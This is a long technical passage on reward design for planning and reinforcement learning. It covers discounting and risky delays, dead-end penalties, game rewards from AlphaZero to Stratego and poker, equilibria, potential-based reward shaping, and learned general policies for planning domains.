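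The preference for B would be correct if the robot, like the courier's van, had a one in ten chance of breaking down between steps, because it would then complete route A with probability 0.387 and route B with probability 0.45. For a reliable robot, the same discount factor amounts to planning for breakdowns that won't happen. Georgiev and colleagues accept that discounting may be fine in very unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but consider it dangerous in robotics.

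Discounting also affects choices between routes that always reach the goal. Suppose route C takes either 1 step or 21 steps, with equal probability. It takes 11 steps on average, one more than route A. At γ = 0.9 its expected return is ½(1 + 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.561, compared with 0.387 for A, so the robot prefers the route that is slower on average. Route C has the same expected return as a certain arrival after about six and a half steps.

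This happens because γᵀ is a convex function of the arrival time T, which means that its curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Arriving at step 1 instead of step 10 raises the return by 0.613, while arriving at step 21 instead of step 10 lowers it by only 0.266. An even chance of the two changes is therefore a good bet. In general, Jensen's inequality gives

E[γᵀ] ≥ γ^E[T],

and the two sides are equal only when the arrival time is certain. For a fixed average delay, a discounted goal reward always favours an uncertain arrival time over a certain one. Undiscounted step costs depend only on the average, so they rank A above C.

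Economists have studied the same effect in people. A time lottery pays a fixed prize at a random date, and *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022) explains that anyone who maximises expected discounted value with a convex discount function must prefer the lottery to receiving the prize on the lottery's average date. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) found that almost all subjects violated this prediction in an experiment with real incentives. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), only 2.9% of them took the risky option in all five choices and 12.4% always took the safe one, so most had no single attitude to risky delays. The experiment involved money rather than robots, but it is a reason to doubt that a designer who picks γ = 0.9 also wants the preference for risky delays that it implies.

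In a broad class of economic models of choice, the taste for risky delays follows from stochastic impatience, which is a preference for pairing the larger prize with the earlier date. Someone with this preference would rather have an even chance of $100 today or $20 next month than an even chance of $20 today or $100 next month. DeJarnette and colleagues show that a theory can combine stochastic impatience with aversion to risky delays only by relaxing one of the usual axioms about chance. Without stochastic impatience, a simple generalisation of expected discounted utility can allow that aversion.

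One way to remove discounting's bias towards variable arrival times is to take the logarithm of the discounted reward before averaging. Since log γᵀ = T log γ, and log γ is negative, maximising this average is the same as minimising the expected arrival time, which is the undiscounted objective of the stochastic shortest path problem. This objective is neutral towards risky delays, but it can't rank policies that each have some chance of never arriving, because they all score minus infinity.

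### Probability first, or a price on failure

When failure is unavoidable, a planner can simply maximise the probability of reaching the goal. The highest achievable probability P\*(s) is 1 in a goal state, and elsewhere it satisfies

P\*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P\*(s′).

This is equivalent to the goal reward with γ = 1, so it ranks route A above route B but doesn't account for how long a route takes.

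Maximising the probability of reaching the goal can also trap the robot in a loop. In the house with the sticking door, the robot can reach the workshop with probability 1 from every room, so going back to the hall scores the same as moving on. If the robot picks any action that achieves the maximum, it can go back and forth for ever without reaching the workshop. Solvers therefore need an extra check to detect and escape such loops.

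In 2012, Kolobov and colleagues and Teichteil-Königsbuch both proposed adding cost as a second criterion. Write P(π) for the probability that policy π reaches the goal and K(π) for its expected cost on the runs that do. Policy π₂ is better than π₁ if

P(π₂) > P(π₁), or P(π₂) = P(π₁) and K(π₂) < K(π₁).

In Teichteil-Königsbuch's example, this selects the lower-cost of the two policies that succeed 95% of the time, with an average cost of about 1.05 per successful run.

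Kolobov and colleagues solve the problem in two stages. They first compute P\* and discard every action that would lower the probability of success. Then they remove the dead ends and replace each remaining transition probability P(s′ | s, a) with

P(s′ | s, a) · P\*(s′) / P\*(s).

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of moving to s′ given that the run eventually succeeds. The new model has no dead ends, so it is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, and its solution minimises the cost of successful runs. The second stage also stops the robot from pacing, because every extra step now adds to that cost.

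This ordering is lexicographic, meaning that no saving in cost can compensate for even the smallest drop in the probability of success. If route B succeeded 999,999 times in a million and route A took a year, the robot would still take route A. The ordering seems much less sensible for most errands, but Kolobov and colleagues defend it for an Everest expedition, where a dead end means death and the climbers treat death as an infinite cost.

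Another difficulty is deciding whether to count the steps taken in failed runs. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, each of which reaches the goal half the time. The first always takes 4 steps and ends either at the goal or in a pit. The second reaches the goal after 1 step with probability 0.4. Otherwise it takes 12 more steps, after which the robot reaches the goal with probability 1/6 or falls into a pit. If only successful runs count, the second route looks better, averaging 3.4 steps against 4. If failed runs count too, the first looks better, averaging 4 steps against 8.2.

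*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a criterion that still puts the probability of success first, but also counts the costs of failed runs up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. The agent can then take a give-up action, which ends the run at no further cost. This seems the better choice when failed runs use real resources, such as a robot's battery.

The main alternative is to put a finite price D on failure. The objective is then to minimise

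expected cost before success or failure + D · (probability of failure).

Route A costs 10 and route B costs 2 + D/2, so A is better only if D is greater than 16. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who has an expensive concert ticket and remembers the concert only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly get them there, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. At worst they lose the price of the ticket, so they should take the cheap flight. If they put the probability of arriving first, they would hire the jet whatever it cost.

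With a fixed penalty D for dead ends, a state from which the robot could still reach the goal may have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D = 20 and the only action in some state costs 2.1, reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost of this state is 2.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.1, while the cost of being in a dead end is 20. A larger penalty would fix this state, but for every penalty there can be another state with the same problem.

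Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state by paying D. The Bellman equation becomes

C(s) = min{D, min over a of [cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · C(s′)]}.

Formally, giving up is an extra action that incurs a penalty of D and moves the agent straight to the goal. Some policy now reaches the goal from every state, so the problem is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem again and standard algorithms can solve it. The planner also doesn't have to find the dead ends in advance.

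The drawback of a finite penalty is that the robot may give up too early. In the example, it gives up at the start if D is below 4, takes route B if D is between 4 and 16, and takes route A if D is above 16. At exactly 16, both routes have an expected cost of 10, and a planner could return either even though route B fails half the time, because the probability of success matters only through its effect on expected cost.

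Kolobov and colleagues prove that each problem has a penalty threshold above which every optimal policy has the highest possible probability of reaching the goal, but they know of no principled way to find that threshold. If route B fails with probability p, the penalty has to exceed 8/p for the robot to choose A. This is 16 for an even chance of failure, 800 for a one in a hundred chance and 8 million for one in a million. So no single finite penalty makes the robot choose the safer route on every map. This isn't a problem if the penalty reflects how bad failure really is, because the designer then wants the robot to take a small enough risk.

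In practice, guessing a large penalty can work well. Kolobov and colleagues compared the two approaches on 21 benchmark problems, most with unavoidable dead ends. They tried to choose a sensible penalty by looking at each problem, and D = 500 gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria every time. Solving the finite-penalty version was also at least ten times as fast as solving the version that puts probability first. The difference was largest when the robot could be certain of reaching the goal, because the probability solver still had to check for loops among many equally good actions.

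### How the step cost changes the route past a hazard

Many designers choose a reward for success, a penalty for failure and a small penalty per step, without explicitly expressing the failure penalty as a number of steps. Together, these three values determine how much risk the agent takes. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig show how sensitive the agent's behaviour is to these values in *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of their AI textbook.

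In one example, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four columns and three rows. The second square of the middle row is a wall. The top right square is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square below it is an exit with a reward of −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips sideways with probability 0.1 for each side. An agent that hits the wall or the edge stays where it is. Because of the slipping, the fixed plan "up, up, right, right, right" reaches the +1 exit only about 33% of the time.

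There is no discounting, and each step outside the exits has the same reward. The two exits differ by 2, so dividing 2 by the penalty per step gives the number of steps worth taking to swap a certain bad exit for a certain good one.

| Reward per step | Steps worth taking for the better exit | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | About 1 or fewer | Head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |
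| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | About 5 to 24 | Take the shortest way to the good exit, past the bad one if necessary |
| −0.04 | 50 | Usually go the long way round, but accept some risk |
| −0.0221 to 0 | More than 90 | Take no risk of the bad exit at all |
| Above 0 | No limit | Avoid both exits for ever |

Other ranges have other optimal policies, which Russell and Norvig leave as an exercise. At −0.04, the agent in the third square of the bottom row has a close choice between going up, past the bad exit, and going left, all the way round the wall. Gao (2021), in *Lecture 18 Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, calculates the expected value of the next square as 0.632 for going up and 0.651 for going left, so the agent goes left.

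One row up, the agent stands right beside the bad exit. If it moves up towards the good exit, it has a one in ten chance of slipping into the bad one. It could avoid this risk by pushing left into the wall until it slips up or down, but each push has only a one in five chance of moving it, so it would need five pushes on average. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, those pushes would lose it 0.2 on average, and it could still end up in the bottom row again. The square is worth about 0.55 under this safe policy and 0.66 if the agent moves up, so the agent takes the risk. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, five pushes lose only 0.05, and pushing into the wall is better.

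A time limit can have a similar effect. If the agent in the bottom row has only three steps left, it has to go up to have any chance of reaching the good exit. With a hundred steps left, it has time to go left. The best action then depends on the time remaining as well as on the square.

When the reward per step is positive, a policy that never reaches an exit collects an infinite total. This breaks the second assumption of the stochastic shortest path problem, which requires never arriving to have infinite cost. Discounting makes the total finite, but the agent may still do best by never leaving the grid. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 0.01 per step gives a discounted total of only 0.1 over an endless run, so an agent at the start heads for the good exit. At 0.2 per step, the total is 2, and the agent stays in the grid.

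## Games: rewarding a win when an opponent also chooses

In a game, much of the uncertainty comes from an opponent who picks moves to stop the player from winning, whereas a sticking door opens with a fixed probability regardless of the robot's goal. The reward for winning is easy to define, but the opponent makes it harder to work out which policy maximises it.

### Chess as a reward problem

The designer recasts chess by making each position a state and each legal move an action. Every move has a reward of 0 except the last, which brings 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program trained on this reward. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

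In chess, the state has to include more than the pieces on the board. The game is a draw if a position occurs for the third time or if fifty moves pass without a capture or pawn move, and the right to castle depends on earlier moves. AlphaZero's network therefore receives the last eight positions, the castling rights, and counts of repetitions and of moves since the last capture or pawn move.

AlphaZero's reward is undiscounted because discounting could make the program prefer a risky quick win to a certain slow one, just as it made the robot prefer the route that might end in a pit. The designers also added their own rule for training, which stopped chess games that went on too long and counted them as draws.

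Board games suit reward maximisation unusually well. The rules define winning, and a program can detect checkmate without any judgement. Games can also be simulated quickly and safely. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training, and its many early blunders did no harm. Few tasks outside games have all these advantages.

### Learning from the final result

For any position, AlphaZero's neural network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation goes down a tree of positions, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to high values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it uses the network's estimate instead of playing on to the end, and updates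 the average values of the moves that led there. The program then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the simulations chose it.

When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

for the positions in the game, where π(a) is the share of simulations that chose move a. A further small term keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first part moves the value estimates towards the actual results, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards the choices made by the search. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. The result z is the only information about what counts as good play, and it reaches the early moves through the value estimates.

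After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion chess program at the time. The fully trained version won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish examined 70 million. The same method also worked for shogi and Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

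AlphaZero still needed the rules to simulate moves. Its successor MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns a model of the game instead. The model only has to predict the quantities that the search uses, which are the reward, the value and the probabilities of moves, and doesn't have to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games. The real game still supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result, so MuZero didn't learn for itself what counts as winning.

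Researchers are still improving this method. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes several programs that begin some self-play games from intermediate positions. One of them, KataGo, is among the strongest open-source Go programs.

### When the opponent adapts

A game against a fixed opponent is an ordinary MDP in which the opponent is part of the environment. The player moves, the opponent replies, and the probability of each next position is the probability of the reply that leads to it.

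Suppose a player can either make a solid move that leads to a draw, or set a trap that wins if the opponent overlooks it and loses otherwise. Against someone who overlooks it 80% of the time, the trap has an expected return of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and is the better move. After a few defeats, the opponent overlooks it only 10% of the time. This change in the transition probabilities lowers the trap's expected return to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, even though the reward for each outcome is the same.

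If the goal is to maximise the probability of winning minus that of losing, this reward ranks policies correctly against every opponent, and so meets the strongest standard of a faithful recasting. But the ranking depends on the opponent, so a player who doesn't know the opponent can't tell which policy is best. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed replacing the MDP with a model that includes the opponent's choices. Shapley (1953) introduced this model in *Stochastic Games*. A retrospective by Solan and Vieille (2015), also called *Stochastic games*, describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

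A two-player zero-sum Markov game has states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, o), and a reward R(s, a, o), where a is the player's action and o is the opponent's. The player tries to maximise the return and the opponent tries to minimise it. If the opponent has only one action, the game is an MDP.

Littman judges a policy by its return against the opponent that is worst for it. The best return that a player can guarantee in this sense is the minimax value, which satisfies

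V(s) = max over π of [min over o of Σ π(a) · Q(s, a, o)],

where π(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a, and

Q(s, a, o) = R(s, a, o) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, o) · V(s′).

In games with alternating turns, such as chess, the player doesn't need to randomise. The value of a position is the highest value among the next positions on the player's turn, and the lowest on the opponent's. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the kind of tree search they use converges to the minimax value in zero-sum games.

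Under minimax, the trap is worth −1 and the solid move is worth 0, so the player takes the draw. But the reward itself doesn't require this caution. A grandmaster who plays twenty amateurs at once may well score better by setting traps. Minimax adds an assumption about the opponent that is most reasonable when the opponent is strong or unknown.

### Why the best policy may be random

Every finite MDP with discounting has an optimal policy that is deterministic. A game in which both players choose at the same time may not. In rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s be the probabilities with which a player chooses rock, paper and scissors. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is

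p − s against rock, s − r against paper, and r − p against scissors.

These three numbers add up to 0, so the smallest is at most 0. It equals 0 only if all three are 0, which requires r = p = s = ⅓. The minimax value is therefore 0, and a player can guarantee it only by choosing each option with probability ⅓. Any deterministic policy loses every round to an opponent who knows it.

Treating a perfect opponent as part of the environment can still produce a policy that other opponents can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a perfect opponent chooses each option at random with equal probability, so every policy has an expected reward of 0 and "always rock" is an optimal policy for that MDP. But "always rock" loses every round to someone who always chooses paper.

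Littman demonstrated the difference with a simple soccer game on a grid of 20 squares, where a defender who guesses the attacker's move can block it. He trained two policies with ordinary Q-learning and two with minimax-Q, which uses the minimax value in its updates. All four won more than 99% of completed games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5% of their games against these challengers, whereas a perfect policy would have won half. The Q-learning policies won none, largely because Q-learning is designed to find deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

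### Hidden information

The value of a bet in poker depends on what the player would have done with other cards, unlike the minimax value of a chess position, which both players can see in full. Suppose a player with an unbeatable hand bets 1 chip into a pot of 1. The opponent can fold, or pay 1 chip to call. If the player never bluffs with a weak hand, the opponent should fold, and the strong hand wins 1 chip. If more than a third of the player's bets in this situation are bluffs, the opponent should call, and the same bet with the same strong hand wins 2.

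This dependence defeats the kind of search AlphaZero uses. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round won or lost with scissors counts double. The best policy is to choose rock and paper 40% of the time each, and scissors 20%. Suppose the first player chooses in secret and the second then replies. If both play their best policies, each of the first player's options has a value of 0. A search that looks one move ahead and uses these values therefore cannot recover the right proportions. It could choose rock every time, but the opponent would then reply with paper, and rock would be worth −1.

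*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by adding beliefs to the state. In its example, two players each hold one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In an altered version, only a referee sees the cards. The players announce their probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the actual card. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each player is to hold each card.

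The altered game is strategically identical to the original but has no private information, so each state again has a unique minimax value. However, the problem is much larger. The state now includes 104 probabilities, one for each player and card, and a single action consists of 156 probabilities. The method also assumes that both players know each other's policies. Brown and colleagues' program ReBeL nevertheless beat a top professional at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

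A hold'em player can have only 1,326 hands, whereas the board game Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of hidden pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program. Ataraxos learns by playing against itself and trains a separate network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples likely arrangements, tries out candidate moves in each, and becomes more likely to play the moves that do best. Training cost a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

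Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, did the same for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Their program, Obscuro, relies on search and uses Stockfish to evaluate positions. It samples a few hundred positions consistent with its observations, computes an approximate equilibrium, and sometimes chooses at random between two or three moves.

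Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe the simplest of these recent methods in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which each player tries to find and capture the other's base. Their agent trained only against its current self, without human games, and received a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. Training started with the bases only a few squares apart, because an untrained agent almost never captures a distant base and so almost never receives a reward. The trained agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

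### What counts as winning

The rules of a game determine who has won, but not what a draw is worth. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played only Go and maximised the probability of winning. AlphaZero's reward for a draw is halfway between its rewards for a win and a loss, so a certain draw is worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. Sokota and colleagues gave Niemeijer a similar incentive by paying $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

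Other players have different priorities. Suppose a solid opening wins 10% of the time, draws 85% and loses 5%, while a sharp opening wins 35%, draws 20% and loses 45%. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, their expected rewards are as follows.

| The player's situation | Reward for a draw | Solid opening | Sharp opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A draw is enough to win the tournament | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
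| A draw counts as half a win | 0 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| A win earns three points and a draw one | −⅓ | −0.23 | −0.17 |
| Only a win in the last round is enough | −1 | −0.80 | −0.30 |

A player who must win the last round should therefore choose the sharp opening, even though it loses nine times as often. A program trained with a reward of 0 for a draw would choose the solid one. The designer could instead treat the whole tournament as one game, include the standings in the state, and reward only finishing first. The value of a draw in each round would then follow from the tournament's rules, but the designer would still have to decide whether second place was worth anything.

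Rewarding the margin of victory can favour a different move from rewarding the win alone. Suppose one move in Go wins by 1 point with probability 0.95, another wins by 20 points with probability 0.8, and both otherwise lose by 1 point. If a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns −1, the first move has the higher expected reward, 0.9 against 0.6. But the second has the higher expected margin, 15.8 points against 0.9. A player who only wants to win should choose the first move. Someone playing for money per point should choose the second, because the margin is part of that player's goal. Some designers, however, use a game's score only as a stand-in for winning. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the rules make the score the goal.

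Some people play mainly for enjoyment or in a certain style. A parent teaching a child chess may want a close and interesting game, but an agent rewarded only for winning would have no reason to prolong it. In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) argues that AI research has concentrated on rational decision-making because it is easy to measure, and has often overlooked style. Lin proposes measures of style that could help fill this gap. A designer could try to reward an agent for style or for entertaining its opponent, but would lose much of the convenience of games, because the rules don't define either goal and the final position doesn't show whether the agent has achieved it.

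### When the players' rewards don't cancel out

If one player needs a win and the other needs only a draw, the game is still zero-sum, because a draw is as bad for one as it is good for the other. If both need a win, a draw is worth −1 to each, so both want to avoid it. The game is then general-sum, meaning that each player has a separate reward and these rewards need not add up to zero.

Suppose two robots reach a narrow door from opposite sides, and each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes gets 2 and the one that waits gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0, and if both go, they collide and each gets −10. Once one robot settles on a policy, the other has an ordinary maximisation problem. It should wait if its opponent goes, and go if its opponent waits. But each robot's best choice depends on the other's, so maximisation alone doesn't determine what the pair will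 do.

The usual solution concept is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. The robots have two deterministic equilibria, one for each order of going through the door, and each robot prefers the one in which it goes first. If both act on that preference, they collide. In a random equilibrium, each robot goes with probability 2/13, but its expected reward is only about 0.15, less than the 1 it would get by going second in a deterministic equilibrium. But in a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, and a player can safely follow its part of any of them.

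In a game with many states, a Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of policies, each depending only on the current state, such that no player can gain by changing their own policy, whatever the starting state. With discounting, at least one such equilibrium always exists. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete, which puts it in the same class of difficulty as finding a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game. Deng and colleagues consider an efficient general algorithm unlikely.

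A designer who controls both robots could give each robot the sum of their rewards. Both would then maximise the same number. But the sum is 3 whichever robot goes first, so they would still need a convention for who gives way.

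## What is lost when a planner's problem is handed to a learner

A reward can represent a planning goal exactly and still make the problem much harder to solve, mainly because the usual translation leaves out the definitions of the actions. A robot that tries actions at random may never reach the goal, and until it does, it learns almost nothing about how to get there. AlphaZero avoided this difficulty because every game it played ended and gave it a result.

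### What a planner can work out from the actions

In the parcel problem, the action definitions specify that the robot must be in the hall to pick up the parcel, and they imply that it can get there through the kitchen in two steps. A planner can combine these facts before the robot moves. A standard reinforcement learner receives only the current state and a reward of −1, which is the same whether the robot has just picked up the parcel or is pacing between two rooms.

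Planners use the definitions to compute heuristics, which estimate the distance to the goal. Gehring and colleagues use two heuristics that assume actions never delete facts, so anything that becomes true stays true. On this assumption, the robot needs two moves to reach the hall and one action to pick up the parcel. It still counts as being in the workshop, so the estimate is 3 actions, although it really needs 5. The estimate is too low, but computing it takes no trial and error, and the same calculation works for lorries, lifts or satellites.

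The definitions are also far more compact than a table of states. Algorithms such as linear programming can solve a finite MDP in time polynomial in its number of states and actions, but n facts can describe up to 2ⁿ states. Suppose the robot has to sort 20 parcels among the five rooms and can carry any number of them. The description needs only 125 facts, but there are 5 × 6²⁰ states, or about 18 quadrillion, and value iteration would have to update each one many times.

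Planning from the compact description is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and most researchers believe none exists. The two results are consistent because the first measures time against the size of the table and the second against the size of the description.

The hardness result applies to planners too, so a planner isn't guaranteed to find a plan quickly. But many practical problems are much easier than the worst case, and you can often see why from the preconditions and effects of their actions.

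### Why random exploration fails

A sparse reward gives no information about progress until the learner reaches the goal. Suppose each step offers four actions and only one sequence of 20 actions reaches the goal. The chance of choosing that sequence at random is (¼)²⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. Even if a million sequences worked, a random run would succeed only about once in 1.1 million attempts. This problem is easy to miss in small examples. In the five-room house, a robot choosing at random among the possible actions would complete the five-step parcel plan once in 48 attempts, but some competition problems need more than 1,000 steps.

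A reward of −1 per step slightly helps the learner explore. If its value estimates start at 0, the estimates for visited states fall, so it tends to try new states. Gehring and colleagues chose this reward partly for that reason. But the reward doesn't indicate which new states are closer to the goal.

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on ten planning domains, which are families of problems with the same types of action. It solved no test problems in six of them. The researchers think a larger search budget might improve this result. Their own method, which uses a planner's search to look for goals during training, did much better in most domains, but on a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles it never found a solution in training and solved none of the 1,000 test puzzles. Two earlier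 learning methods, which searched for longer after each failure, solved all of them.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

One way to help the learner is to reward progress. A plain bonus for each step towards the parcel would change the goal, because the robot could earn it repeatedly by stepping back and forth. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential function φ, which assigns a number to each state, and replaces the reward r for a step from s to s′ with

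r + γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Over a run of three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes: the middle terms cancel, and a run of T steps leaves only γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 wherever a run ends, only −φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an endless run if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because the other term shrinks to zero. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, which preserves the whole ranking of policies. This holds in every environment because the argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

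For example, we can use the negative of the heuristic as the potential for the parcel problem. The estimate stays at 3 while the robot walks to the hall, because each step towards the parcel takes it further from the workshop. The estimate then falls to 2, 1 and 0. Without discounting, the rewards for the five steps change from −1 each to −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. The return rises by 3, the estimate at the start, both for this plan (from −5 to −2) and for the longer plan through the study (from −7 to −4).

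*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that looping brings no advantage, because the discounted total shaping reward over the whole run is the same for every policy. Single steps in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, contrary to the common claim that looping earns none. The article also gives the converse of the 1999 theorem. If an extra reward depends only on the current step and preserves the best policies in every MDP, it must have the form given in that theorem, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant.

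Preserving the best policy doesn't mean that the learner will find it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. The shaping potential is based on the straight-line distance to the goal and is 0 wherever a run ends. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns an extra reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because the run ends there and the potential jumps to 0. Over a whole run, shaping adds the same amount whether the agent arrives or dies. But the larger immediate reward could easily draw an agent into the lava if it has not yet learned what the goal is worth.

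### Planning heuristics as rewards

Gehring and colleagues tested shaping with planning heuristics in 2021. If the potential were the optimal value of each state, the optimal value under the shaped reward would be 0 everywhere and there would be nothing left to learn. With a less accurate heuristic, the learner only has to learn the correction. Because a heuristic h counts steps without discounting, they converted it to (1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ), the discounted count of h steps, and used the negative of this as the potential. The conversion also keeps the potential finite when the heuristic returns infinity for a dead end.

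They trained a neural network on small problems from eight competition domains. One was Blocksworld, where an arm rearranges towers by moving one block at a time. Its training problems had 2 to 6 blocks and its test problems had 10 to 50. At test time, the network guided a greedy best-first search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimated cost. Each search could evaluate up to 100,000 states. The results for one of the heuristics, averaged over 20 training runs, include the following.

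| Domain | Test problems | Solved with the heuristic alone | Solved after learning without shaping | Solved after learning with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 250 | 126 | 73 | 187 |
| Ferry | 250 | 138 | 40 | 234 |
| Parking | 700 | 607 | 1 | 619 |
| Logistics | 250 | 106 | 0 | 54 |

Shaping worked much better than the sparse reward in all four domains. Learning improved on the planner's heuristic in Blocksworld and Ferry, but the gain in Parking was smaller than the variation between runs, and in Logistics the learned guide was much worse. With the other heuristic, the number of Logistics problems solved fell from 243 to 80.

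Learners with shaping reached the goal about 500 times during training in Logistics, compared with 93 times without it, so a lack of successes in training doesn't explain the failure there. The theorem guarantees only that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and a network trained on small problems can still give poor estimates on large ones.

### One policy for every problem in a domain

A more ambitious aim is to learn a general policy, which solves every problem in a domain without search. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner trained such policies with an actor-critic method in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025, first presented in 2023). The actor gives a probability for each possible next state, and the critic estimates how many steps remain. Both use a graph neural network, which can handle any number of objects because it passes messages between objects that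 appear in the same facts.

One approach is to train on problems small enough to list every state, and to start each update from a state chosen at random. Some of these states are next to the goal, so the learner doesn't have to find the goal by a long random walk. But this approach requires a model of the problem.

The two versions of the method solved 192 and 193 of 220 test problems when they always took the most probable step. The second solved every problem in six of the ten domains, including Blocksworld, but only 36% of those in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Ståhlberg and colleagues traced most of the failures to two causes that a different learning algorithm would not remove.

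The first cause is that the network can represent only properties definable in a logic with two variables and counting. In Logistics, a policy must take into account whether a vehicle carrying a package is already in the package's destination city, which this logic cannot express. Adding this information to the states raised coverage to 91%. In another domain, the agent failed to collect distant rewards because a network with 30 layers cannot measure distances of more than 30 steps. In Spanner, the problem was instead that the learner had encountered too few dead ends, and a version with exact values for small problems solved every test.

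The second cause is a conflict between optimality and generalisation. In Blocksworld, putting every block on the table and then building the required towers always works, but it often takes more moves than necessary. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. This strategy takes four moves. Three are enough, because once A is on the table, C can go straight onto B and then A onto D. In a large problem, many blocks can obstruct each other like this, and finding the fewest blocks to set aside is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no policy that chooses each move in polynomial time can always find a shortest plan.

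A reward of −1 per step trains the learner to find the shortest plan, even if the original goal was only to build the towers. On small training problems, the learner can find short plans by making choices that don't generalise to larger problems. This did little visible harm in the Blocksworld tests, which had up to 20 blocks. On the 16 problems with several towers for which the researchers could compute a shortest plan, the policy's plans took 450 steps in total, compared with an optimal 448.

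In Logistics, Ståhlberg and colleagues changed the objective to maximising the probability of reaching the goal without entering a cycle. To rule out cycles, they allowed only steps that lowered the estimated remaining cost by more than 0.75. Together with the added facts, this raised coverage from 91% to 100%. Plans also shrank from about 4.5 times the optimal length to 1.11 times, although the new objective no longer rewarded short plans.

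### Learned policies against planners in 2026

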